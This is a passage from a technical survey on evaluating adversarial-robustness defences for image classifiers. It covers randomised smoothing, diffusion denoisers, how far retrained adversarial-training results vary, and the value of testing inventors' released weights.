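which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well. Nothing in the argument depends on how anyone trained $f$.

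Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 4σ, even when the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which $R$ is at least that large. The best ImageNet model in the 2019 paper scored 49% at a radius of 0.5. This radius is small, since even a radius of 1 would only allow an attacker to alter about a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. The ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 that RobustBench uses on ImageNet permits changes with an ℓ2 size of up to about 6, so the certified figures are not comparable with its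 leaderboards, which also exclude randomised models.

Barring a sampling error, no future attack can push accuracy below the certified figure, so a certificate avoids the error that weak attacks introduce. Poor training still lowers certified accuracy, just as it lowers robust accuracy. High certified accuracy on a new dataset is good evidence of robustness regardless of who trained the model, but a low figure could result from a bad base classifier, too much noise or too few samples, and the model might still resist every practical attack.

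### Why the base classifier needs training on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but its guarantee is weak for one trained only on clean photographs. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 14 in ℓ2 distance, 28 times the radius of 0.5 that it is meant to protect. The noisy images barely overlap with natural ones, so such a classifier has not learned to classify them. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ they later used for the vote.

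Cao avoided this step because the search for $r$ keeps the noise small enough for an ordinary classifier to tolerate, but this makes the vote very weak. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 either way has a standard deviation of about 0.012, roughly a twentieth of 0.25. With 100,000 samples, Gaussian noise with that standard deviation could certify a radius of at most about 0.05, below the mean change of 0.19 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on Cao's CIFAR-10 network.

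Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured the effect of noise training while testing an alternative to it. Their certified accuracies, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, were:

| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.25 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise | 62% | 52% | 59% | 45% |
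| Ordinary | 32% | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| Ordinary, with a denoiser fitted to it | 50% | 33% | 56% | 41% |
| Ordinary, with a denoiser fitted to other networks | 48% | 31% | 45% | 20% |

An evaluator who applied smoothing to an ordinary ImageNet classifier would measure 4% and might conclude that the defence fails on ImageNet. Training with noise also matters for other kinds of noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for uniform noise, which suits the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy is 69.8% with noise training and 10.2% without it, which is about chance.

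*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) improves on training with noisy images by training the base classifier on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. It keeps the same certificate and attributes its gains entirely to better base classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 43.0% to 57.6%. An evaluation of smoothing on CIFAR-10 that used only the earlier training method would have underestimated the achievable certified accuracy at that radius by almost 15 points, even if its attacks were strong and its proof was correct.

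### Denoisers in place of retraining

Salman and colleagues kept the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, a network that removes the Gaussian noise. The classifier then receives something close to a clean photograph. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form a single base classifier, to which the theorem applies.

They trained some denoisers only to restore the original image. Others also learned to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the clean one, and these worked better even though their images had odd artefacts. Training for matching labels requires gradients from the classifier, so when they assumed no access to its weights, they used other networks as stand-ins, up to 14 of them on CIFAR-10. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services whose models they could not see, and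 it beat smoothing without a denoiser on each. That test used only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each. With so few copies, even a unanimous vote could certify a radius of only about 0.38.

The approach still requires training another network, the denoiser, and each noise level needed its own. The ImageNet denoisers fitted to match labels took 45 to 51 hours to train on four graphics processors, and the computation required kept Salman and colleagues from trying the version that had worked best on CIFAR-10. A poor result on a new dataset could therefore be due to the denoiser.

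Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed this step as well, for datasets where someone has already published a suitable diffusion model. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it, so their inventors have already trained them to denoise at many noise levels. The model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and mixed with noise, where the timestep $t$ sets the proportions. Matching the two kinds of noise only requires the timestep at which

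$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

The method adds noise to the image, scales it, runs the diffusion model once and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Running the full step-by-step generation gave sharper images but lower accuracy, because the model tended to add details from other classes.

Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, using a public diffusion model and a public classifier with no training. The previous best was 57%. At a radius of 3, which requires much heavier noise, they certified 13.1%, while the best specially trained model reached 23.4%.

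The 14-point gain at a radius of 0.5 is not all due to the denoiser. Their classifier had 305 million parameters and extra training data, which the older methods lacked, and their tables mark this difference. In a fairer test on CIFAR-10, the best specially trained model without extra data had a certified accuracy of 60.4% at the same radius. The ready-made parts reached 55.7% with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and 63.0% with one first trained on a larger dataset. They therefore did well, but beat the specially trained model only when the classifier had extra data.

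### Light retraining helps after all

Diffusion models don't remove noise perfectly. If the true noise is $\epsilon$ and the model's estimate is $\hat\epsilon$, the classifier receives $x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$ instead of $x$, so its inputs differ slightly from the images it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had addressed this by fine-tuning the classifier with randomly chosen noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned it with noise they had searched for because it misleads the classifier even after denoising.

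The CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.5 show how much the base classifier matters when the certificate stays the same.

| Base classifier | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, trained on noise, no denoiser | 43.0% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ResNet-110, ordinary, with diffusion | 45.2% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ResNet-110, fine-tuned on denoised images | 57.0% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
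| ResNet-110, fine-tuned on the most misleading noise | 62.8% | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary, with diffusion | 55.7% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Wide ResNet, fine-tuned on denoised images | 63.8% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Vision transformer with extra data, with diffusion | 63.0% | Carlini and colleagues |
| The same transformer, fine-tuned | 65.5% | Carlini and colleagues |

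With the same ResNet-110 architecture, a classifier that was not retrained, but whose inputs first passed through a diffusion model, did about as well as one trained on noise. This is the best argument for using ready-made parts, because an evaluator can skip retraining and roughly match the original method. But fine-tuning added 8 to 12 points for the two residual networks, so results from ready-made parts alone understate what smoothing can achieve.

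On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 62% for the untouched classifier at a radius of 0.5, 68% with ordinary fine-tuning and 74% with their own fine-tuning method. They certified only 100 images, so each gain is six images and the ranking is less certain than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they used a diffusion model from a public repository. The untouched classifier reached 92.4% at the same radius, while a specially trained model without a denoiser reached 98.2%, so published components can also be mediocre.

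For a dataset such as chest X-rays, there may be no suitable diffusion model to download. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) starts from a general model that generates pictures from written descriptions, and adapts it as a denoiser using a few images that the model generates itself. In experiments, the method protected CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with text, better than earlier methods that had used the full training data. A general picture generator may not denoise X-rays well, but an evaluator could easily check this by comparing the classifier's accuracy on clean and on denoised scans.

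In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still described randomised smoothing as the kind of certificate that scales best to large datasets and models, with better certified accuracy than exact methods. The main complaint is still the amount of computation it needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a simplified version of the network, and certifies images almost ten times faster. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises randomised smoothing for needing thousands of runs per image and for its small chance of a false certificate, usually kept below 0.1%. It proposes a network whose output can change only slowly as the input changes, at sizes of up to billions of parameters. The guarantee is then certain and needs no sampling, but it applies to a network designed and trained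 for the purpose, so an evaluator with a new dataset would again have to train the whole classifier.

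## Adversarial training: how far two runs of one recipe differ

Adversarial training fits every weight of the classifier to the dataset, so testing it on new data requires repeating the whole procedure. The effect of retraining is easiest to measure for this defence because many research groups have trained it on CIFAR-10 with the same ε of 8/255. Their results show how much robust accuracy can vary with the same defence and dataset.

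### Attack, then train

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's output is. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. Madry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

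The attacker controls the inner maximum and the trainer the outer minimum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the trainer approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, the loop is:

1. Start from a random change δ within the limit.
2. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and cut off anything beyond ε:
$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$
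3. Repeat step 2, typically ten times with α = 2/255.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The attack is recomputed for each batch against the updated weights, which makes training slow. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) puts one long run of a large CIFAR-10 network at more than 16 days on a machine with four graphics processors. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports that a similar run took six hours on 32 cores of Google's specialised chips.

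Adversarial training takes far more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has more than twenty times as many training images, and each has about fifty times as many values, so one pass through it covers roughly a thousand times as much data. Debenedetti and colleagues left it out as impractical. Rice and colleagues included it, but they continued training from ImageNet models that another group had already made robust. Most evaluators will only ever test adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that others have released.

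Robustness is hard to copy from an adversarially trained model through its data. Ilyas and colleagues used such a model to build a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training images, and found that ordinary training on those images gives some robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed the effect, but it was tiny at 8/255. Under a targeted attack, the model trained normally on the robust images kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained model.

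### A copy that fell 3.66 points short

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models to measure how robustness grows with computing power. One setup copied a recipe from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which trains a WideResNet-70-16 (a network 70 layers deep with 267 million parameters) for the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10, using TRADES, a running average of the weights and a million synthetic images from a diffusion model. The published robust accuracy was 63.58%, but the copy reached 59.92% and the best of the 320 models reached 60.14%.

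The researchers wrote the training code from scratch on top of a public library, but they followed the published descriptions, read the released code and used advice in someone else's re-implementation. When their results did not match the published ones, they rechecked the code, architecture and hyperparameters and found no explanation. They suspect that the recipe depends on details that are lost when the setup changes slightly, though they accept that an exact reproduction may be possible.

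The attack can't explain the gap, because the original model faced at least as hard a test. The original team used AutoAttack together with a further attack and reported the worse result. Debenedetti and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking robustness on some of the test images, which if anything makes their copy look more robust than it is.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap either. The original team trained a smaller network ten times without synthetic images and got 54.44% ± 0.39. If the large network varies about as much, the gap is more than nine times the spread. The team kept the better of two models trained per setting, but with a spread of 0.39 this adds about 0.2 points at most.

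One reported setting does differ. The original networks used the activation function SiLU, and Debenedetti and colleagues list a similar one, GELU. It would be an easy mistake to make, because the original paper cites the GELU paper as a source for SiLU. The difference probably explains only part of the gap, because when Pang and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with a smooth one on a large network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.5 points.

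Other teams' models suggest that the published figure was not a fluke and that something went wrong with the copy. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 from a different team that also used a million synthetic images and scored 63.35%. It also lists two WideResNet-28-10 models, about a seventh of the size, that scored 61.04% and 60.97% with the same amount of synthetic data. All three used modified training losses, so they are not exact replications, but a large network that scores lower than much smaller ones was probably trained incorrectly.

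Someone who saw only the 59.92% would have no reason to suspect this, since it was a respectable score. The gap is also large compared with the gain from more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a curve to their best models in which accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times the computation adds about 1.4 points at this accuracy, well under half the gap.

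Some retrained copies do score close to the original. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) rebuilt two earlier recipes in different software. Their version of Rice and colleagues' large network scored 52.91%, against 53.38% for the original, and their version of a recipe with extra unlabelled images scored 59.45%, against 59.47%. They measured both originals by attacking the released weights themselves, and their figures were within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. Attacking the same weights again therefore changed the result very little, while retraining changed it by between 0.02 and 3.66 points.

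### What a new seed changes

Several groups have trained one recipe repeatedly, changing only the seed. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five such runs with a small ResNet-18. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses three seeds for each of several fast adversarial training methods. The table's rows can be compared on spread but not on robust accuracy, because the attacks and networks differ.

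| CIFAR-10 recipe | Robust accuracy | Runs | Spread (points) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80% | 10 | 0.23 | Gowal and colleagues |
| The same, with extra unlabelled images | 58.41% | 10 | 0.25 | Gowal and colleagues |
| TRADES with weight averaging, WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 10 | 0.39 | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* |
| Plain, ResNet-18 | 52.6% | 5 | 0.18 | *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* |
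| N-FGSM at ε = 10/255 | 22.50% | 3 | 0.89 | *Catastrophic Overfitting* |

The random seed has a similarly small effect when attackers may change only a few pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which used five seeds, also describes accuracy as fairly insensitive to the starting weights. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but it was below one point in all of these studies.

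Runs can agree closely even when training has failed. In the *Catastrophic Overfitting* experiments, two of the older one-step methods scored 74.72% and 71.47% at ε = 2/255, but both scored 0.00% at 10/255, with a spread of 0.00 across seeds. Models that fail this way keep high accuracy on clean images but lose all their robustness. An evaluator who reran either method at 10/255 would get zero every time and learn nothing about how it does at a smaller ε.

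Gowal's team used the same dataset and network size in the first and third rows of the table but changed the recipe. For the third row, they switched to TRADES, added weight averaging, trained for twice as many passes and changed the batch size and learning-rate schedule. Robust accuracy rose by 3.64 points, almost exactly as much as Debenedetti and colleagues lost in their copy.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran each of their own setups only once, but their data suggest that settings affect robust accuracy more than random seeds do. They trained a simple statistical model on 70% of the runs to predict robust accuracy from six settings, such as the loss and network size, and it predicted the remaining runs well. This would have been difficult if chance had played a large part.

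### Weight decay and the stopping point

Pang and colleagues trained models with one standard CIFAR-10 recipe for 110 passes over the training data, changing one setting at a time to measure its effect. Weight decay had one of the largest effects. The table gives their results for a WideResNet-34-10 at the three weight decay values that earlier papers had used.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
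|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy varies by almost 6 points across the three networks, while clean accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points. Evaluators often check a retrained model by comparing its clean accuracy with the published figure, and all three would have passed that check.

Most other settings mattered less. Warming up the learning rate, softening the labels and changing how the network normalises its activations during the attack each changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than a percentage point. But on the small network, the AdamW optimiser gave 42.39%, compared with 48.51% for the usual optimiser. Pang and colleagues list only one starting learning rate for AdamW, so this gap could itself be a tuning error. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the larger network's accuracy under a ten-step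 attack by more than 6 percentage points, and scaling up the learning rate to match reversed most of the drop.

The effect of a setting also depends on the training method. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points to plain adversarial training but only about 1 point to FastAT, a one-step method. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets, so an evaluator testing on X-rays knows that weight decay might matter a great deal, but not which value to use.

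The stopping point can matter even more, and Rice and colleagues found an effect on every dataset they tried. Training to the end lowered robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100, in addition to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet losses already described. On ImageNet, the last five checkpoints of the run averaged 85.5% robust error with a spread of 8.87 points. Two evaluators who stopped the same ImageNet run one pass apart could get results that differ by more than any change of seed in the table above would produce.

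This error is easy to avoid. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robustness on them during training and kept the most robust checkpoint. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint they would have picked using the test set. They also tried heavier penalties on the weights and two popular ways of altering the training images, but none of these did as well as stopping early, even with tuned settings.

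### How much of the newer methods' advantage survives

TRADES is the best case for studying equal tuning, because several groups have retrained it alongside plain adversarial training. Plain training uses only the loss on attacked images. TRADES minimises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL measures how far the attack shifts the network's output probabilities, and β sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and stability under attack.

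On RobustBench, the original released model for TRADES has 53.08% robust accuracy and the one for plain adversarial training has 44.04%. Both are WideResNet-34-10 networks, but the 9-point difference could reflect their training settings as well as the method. Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack results for the same architecture show how much the settings could contribute.

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
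|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads plain training by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. If only TRADES gets the better value, it leads by 5.1 points, and if only plain training gets it, TRADES trails by 1.3. Comparing the methods with different weight decay could therefore exaggerate TRADES's lead or reverse it.

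Gowal and colleagues stopped both TRADES and plain adversarial training early, and found TRADES 1.1 points ahead on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.0 ahead with extra images. This contradicts Rice and colleagues, who had concluded that early stopping removes the advantage of TRADES altogether. The gap is more than four times the spread between seeds for plain adversarial training and agrees in direction with Pang and colleagues' figures, so TRADES is probably better by one or two points.

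MART, a later method that gives more weight to misclassified images, fares worse. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, it matched TRADES when trained without extra images, but with extra images it scored 58.25%, slightly below plain adversarial training's 58.41%. A 20-step attack also greatly overestimated the robustness of one large MART network, which kept 71.08% accuracy under that attack but only 60.63% under their full set of attacks.

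Gains from additional data are more reliable. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, adding a million synthetic images raised the WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73% with the rest of the recipe unchanged. Rice and colleagues found a similar benefit from real unlabelled images, which cut their best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. Both gains exceed 6 points, and the two groups used different code and different extra images, so a lucky setting is unlikely to explain them.

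The method in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* raised the average over five runs from 52.6% to 54.91%, with spreads below 0.2, so chance did not produce the gain. But changing the weight decay improved plain training by more than these 2.3 points, so some of the gain could still be due to tuning.

### Retraining gaps and leaderboard gaps

The scores in these studies are now mostly of historical interest, since the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy. The differences between those scores still matter for reading the leaderboard. Neighbouring models in the top 20, ranked by best known robust accuracy, differ by a median of 0.46 points and at most 1.51. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the top two models are 0.41 points apart.

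If each recipe varies between seeds by 0.39 points, the difference between two single runs varies by about 0.55. Twelve of the nineteen gaps between neighbours in the CIFAR-10 top 20 are smaller than that. Retraining two neighbouring recipes once each with new seeds could easily reverse their order in many cases, even if the settings were copied perfectly.

The effect is much larger when the copy is imperfect. Fifteen leaderboard entries would fall between the published 63.58% and the copy's 59.92%. Adjacent entries in the top 90 are all less than 3 points apart, so a retraining error of this size could move a method past either neighbour.

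The leaderboard can still be accurate about the models it lists, because their weights are fixed and repeated strong attacks on them usually give nearly the same result. But a lead of half a point is not evidence that one training method is better than another, or that the lead will hold when someone uses both methods to train models on new data.

### The same recipe on other datasets

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* also tests the effect of synthetic images on three datasets besides the two CIFAR sets. For each one, it compares a model trained with synthetic images to a model trained without them.

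| Dataset | ε | Without synthetic images | With synthetic images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8/255 | 21.56% | 26.66% | 5.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.9 |

Since one team trained both versions with the same code, many of its errors should cancel in the comparison. The gains on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet are therefore good evidence that the method transfers. The ImageNet gain is less certain, because it is only about one and a half times the variation expected between two single runs if results there vary as much between seeds as on CIFAR-10. The team also used a different architecture on ImageNet and trained for fewer epochs, so the smaller gain may not be due to the dataset.

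The comparison would be much less reliable if an outsider retrained only the version with synthetic images and took the baseline from the paper. An error as large as the one in Debenedetti and colleagues' copy would erase most of the gain on SVHN or Tiny-ImageNet and turn the ImageNet gain into a loss.

A new dataset also has no published robust accuracy to aim for. Debenedetti and colleagues could see that their copy had fallen short because they had 63.58% to compare it with, but someone who trains the first robust classifier for a set of X-rays has no such figure. Results from another dataset may be a poor substitute. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, cite earlier work in which altering images without changing their meaning drastically changed a model's robustness, even after retraining on the altered images.

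## Testing released models only where they exist

A model retrained on a new dataset has no published figure to compare with, so nobody can tell whether it performs as well as it should. One remedy is to test each defence only on datasets where its inventors claimed it works, and to attack the inventors' own weights if they are available. This removes most of the doubt about bad training, but leaves many defences and nearly all datasets untested.

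### Staying on the inventors' datasets

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested each of nine defences only on a dataset for which its inventors had claimed robustness. When the inventors had used both MNIST and a larger dataset, the team tested only on the larger one. They tested six defences on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. They also kept to the limit each paper had set on the attacker's changes, so a successful attack contradicted a claim in the paper. But when Carlini and Wagner moved Li and Li's detector from ImageNet to MNIST and CIFAR-10, its failure there did not contradict any claim Li and Li had made.

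The rule requires testing a defence on its original dataset, but not with its original weights. Only four of the nine defences had complete public code at the time, and Athalye and colleagues worked largely from their own re-implementations. Because they stayed on the original datasets, they could still check their results against published figures. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues also got 80% under the inventors' attack, then lowered it to 30% with their own. Since the model had matched the published result, a training mistake is unlikely to explain the drop.

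PixelDefend was less straightforward to test. It cleans an image with a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is, by looking for a more probable image within ε of the input. Song and colleagues, who proposed it, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used a PixelCNN++, a later variant, because a trained one was available. Its output has a different form from a PixelCNN's, so they had to convert it into a separate probability for each of the 256 possible colour values.

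Because of this substitution, Athalye and colleagues attacked a slightly different defence from the one Song and colleagues had published. If the new network is worse at recognising adversarial changes as improbable, or if the conversion has a bug, the cleaning step removes less and the defence looks weaker than it is. A better network could have the opposite effect. Athalye and colleagues report 9% accuracy under their attack, but not whether their version had reached 46% under the original attacks, so the check that worked for thermometer encoding is missing here.

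The way the attack works is some reassurance. The cleaned image $g(x)$ is always close to the input $x$, so Athalye and colleagues ran the real cleaning step forwards but ignored it when they computed the gradient of the classifier $f$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It suits any cleaning step that changes the image only slightly, and PixelDefend's output stays within ε of its input whichever network it uses. The choice of network could have changed the 9% by several points, but it probably doesn't account for most of the fall from 46%.

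Defense-GAN, from Samangouei and colleagues, replaces each image with the closest picture that a generator network can produce. Its inventors had not shown that it works on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST, although results on MNIST often don't hold on other datasets. They trained the generator themselves with the inventors' code, then searched its possible outputs for pictures that resembled the original digit but got a different label. The search always succeeded, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. But these pictures did not fool the full defence, because its own search for the closest picture is imperfect and replaced them with different ones. An attack using BPDA reduced accuracy to 55%.

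The 55% figure comes from a generator that the attackers had trained, so staying on MNIST did not remove the retraining problem. It is hard to say whether a mistake in training it would raise or lower the result, since the flaw in Defense-GAN's search made the defence harder to attack. Moving to CIFAR-10 would still have been worse, because Athalye and colleagues would have needed a generator for a harder dataset, with no published result to check it against.

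### Attacking the inventors' own weights

An evaluator who attacks the weights that produced a published result does not have to worry about retraining. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues list releasing code and trained models among the ways to avoid severe flaws in an evaluation, arguing that some researchers lack the resources to train the model themselves. They also ask for the exact model that produced the paper's results, because results from any other model may not be comparable, and for a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a given input.

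The four errors in a robustness measurement show why the exact model matters. With the same weights and the same test images, the losses from tuning and implementation and the noise from the seed are identical in the old and new measurements. They cancel, which leaves

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}_{\text{old}}-\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{old}}-W_{\text{new}},$$

where $W$ is the overestimate from a weak attack. Any fall in accuracy must come from a better attack.

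In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from leading conferences and got the code for every one, either from a public release or by asking. For at least four, they state that they attacked weights the inventors supplied. One of these defences trains several networks together and rewards them for making varied predictions. Its inventors had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 against ten-step gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues kept the weights and improved the attack in stages.

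| Attack on the same weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, with three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added, starting from heavily altered images | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

All 48 points of apparent robustness came from a weak attack. If Tramèr and colleagues had trained the networks themselves, the defence's inventors could have blamed the training for the result. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

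A released model is easier to examine if a defence's inventors also release the code for their own attacks. One of the thirteen defences detects adversarial speech recordings, and its inventors had tried an attack much like the one that later broke it. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in that earlier attack but couldn't confirm it, because the inventors had not published its code.

### A gap left by missing weights

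Even in this study, Tramèr and colleagues had to do some training. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs them mathematically, and its classifier trains on the reconstructed images. Tramèr and colleagues obtained two CIFAR-10 models from ME-Net's inventors, both using a reconstruction method called USVT, and later trained a third using a slower reconstruction method, nuclear-norm minimisation. The table gives accuracy under their best attack at ε = 8/255.

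| Reconstruction method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| USVT | 15% (inventors' model) | 32% (inventors' model) |
| Nuclear norm | 13% (trained by Tramèr and colleagues) | Not tested |

Before improving the attack, they ran the inventors' version on the two USVT models and got 35% and 50%, in line with the original paper. They had no such check for the model they trained, but its 13% is close to the 15% for the inventors' model with the other reconstruction method. This makes a serious training mistake unlikely, though the two reconstruction methods may not be equally robust.

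Tramèr and colleagues explain in a footnote why they did not test this combination. They could not get a trained model, and estimated that training one would take on the order of ten years of processor time. At about a second per reconstruction, that is enough time to reconstruct every CIFAR-10 training image roughly 6,000 times. They left the model out instead of attacking an imitation that needed less computation.

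That was the right decision, but doing this routinely would favour defences that are harder to train, because outsiders are less likely to test them unless the inventors release the weights. In this case the omission probably matters little. On the USVT models, the attack reduced the adversarially trained version to 32% accuracy, while adversarial training without ME-Net kept more than 40% on the same network. Nuclear-norm reconstruction would have had to work much better than USVT to make combining ME-Net with adversarial training worthwhile.

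### Collections of released models

Released weights let researchers compare many defended models without training any. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models and accepted only models whose original code and weights were public. They explain in the appendix that they wanted to prevent implementation errors like those a critic had found in an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

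Two of the 16 models are undefended, which leaves seven defended models for CIFAR-10 and seven for ImageNet. The only named defence on both lists compresses the image as a JPEG file before classifying it, and needs no training. The benchmark therefore provides very little evidence about how a trained defence carries over from one dataset to the other. Both lists include forms of adversarial training, but the strongest ImageNet model adds denoising layers to a much deeper network, and its intended ε is 16/255 instead of 8/255.

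Released models are also hard to compare. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Dong and colleagues measured 56.8% accuracy for TRADES and 0.0% for another defence, DeepDefense, under the same gradient attack. But DeepDefense was designed to resist changes measured in ℓ2, and its released model is a simple five-layer network, while the TRADES model is a much larger residual network trained for almost exactly this test. Retraining both defences on one architecture would separate the effect of the defence from that of the network, but would bring back the risk of training errors.

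Even with good weights, testing with a weak attack can overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues criticise Dong and colleagues' benchmark because its results sometimes suggest more robustness than the original papers reported. For TRADES, the lowest accuracy that Dong and colleagues found at 8/255 was 55.8%, while the released model now has 53.08% on RobustBench.

RobustBench is larger and has stricter rules. To enter a model, its inventors need a public paper and must share the weights with the organisers, though not necessarily with everyone. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model based on its inventors' own AutoAttack results, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if they never receive the weights. If the inventors agree, the organisers add the weights to a public library, from which anyone can load a model with two lines of code.

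The leaderboard is therefore larger than the library. In 2021, the leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had 63 models, and 39 of them were in the library. The ImageNet leaderboard had six models, and five of them were in the library. The collection has grown a great deal since then, as Bunzel's count shows, but has not added a dataset.

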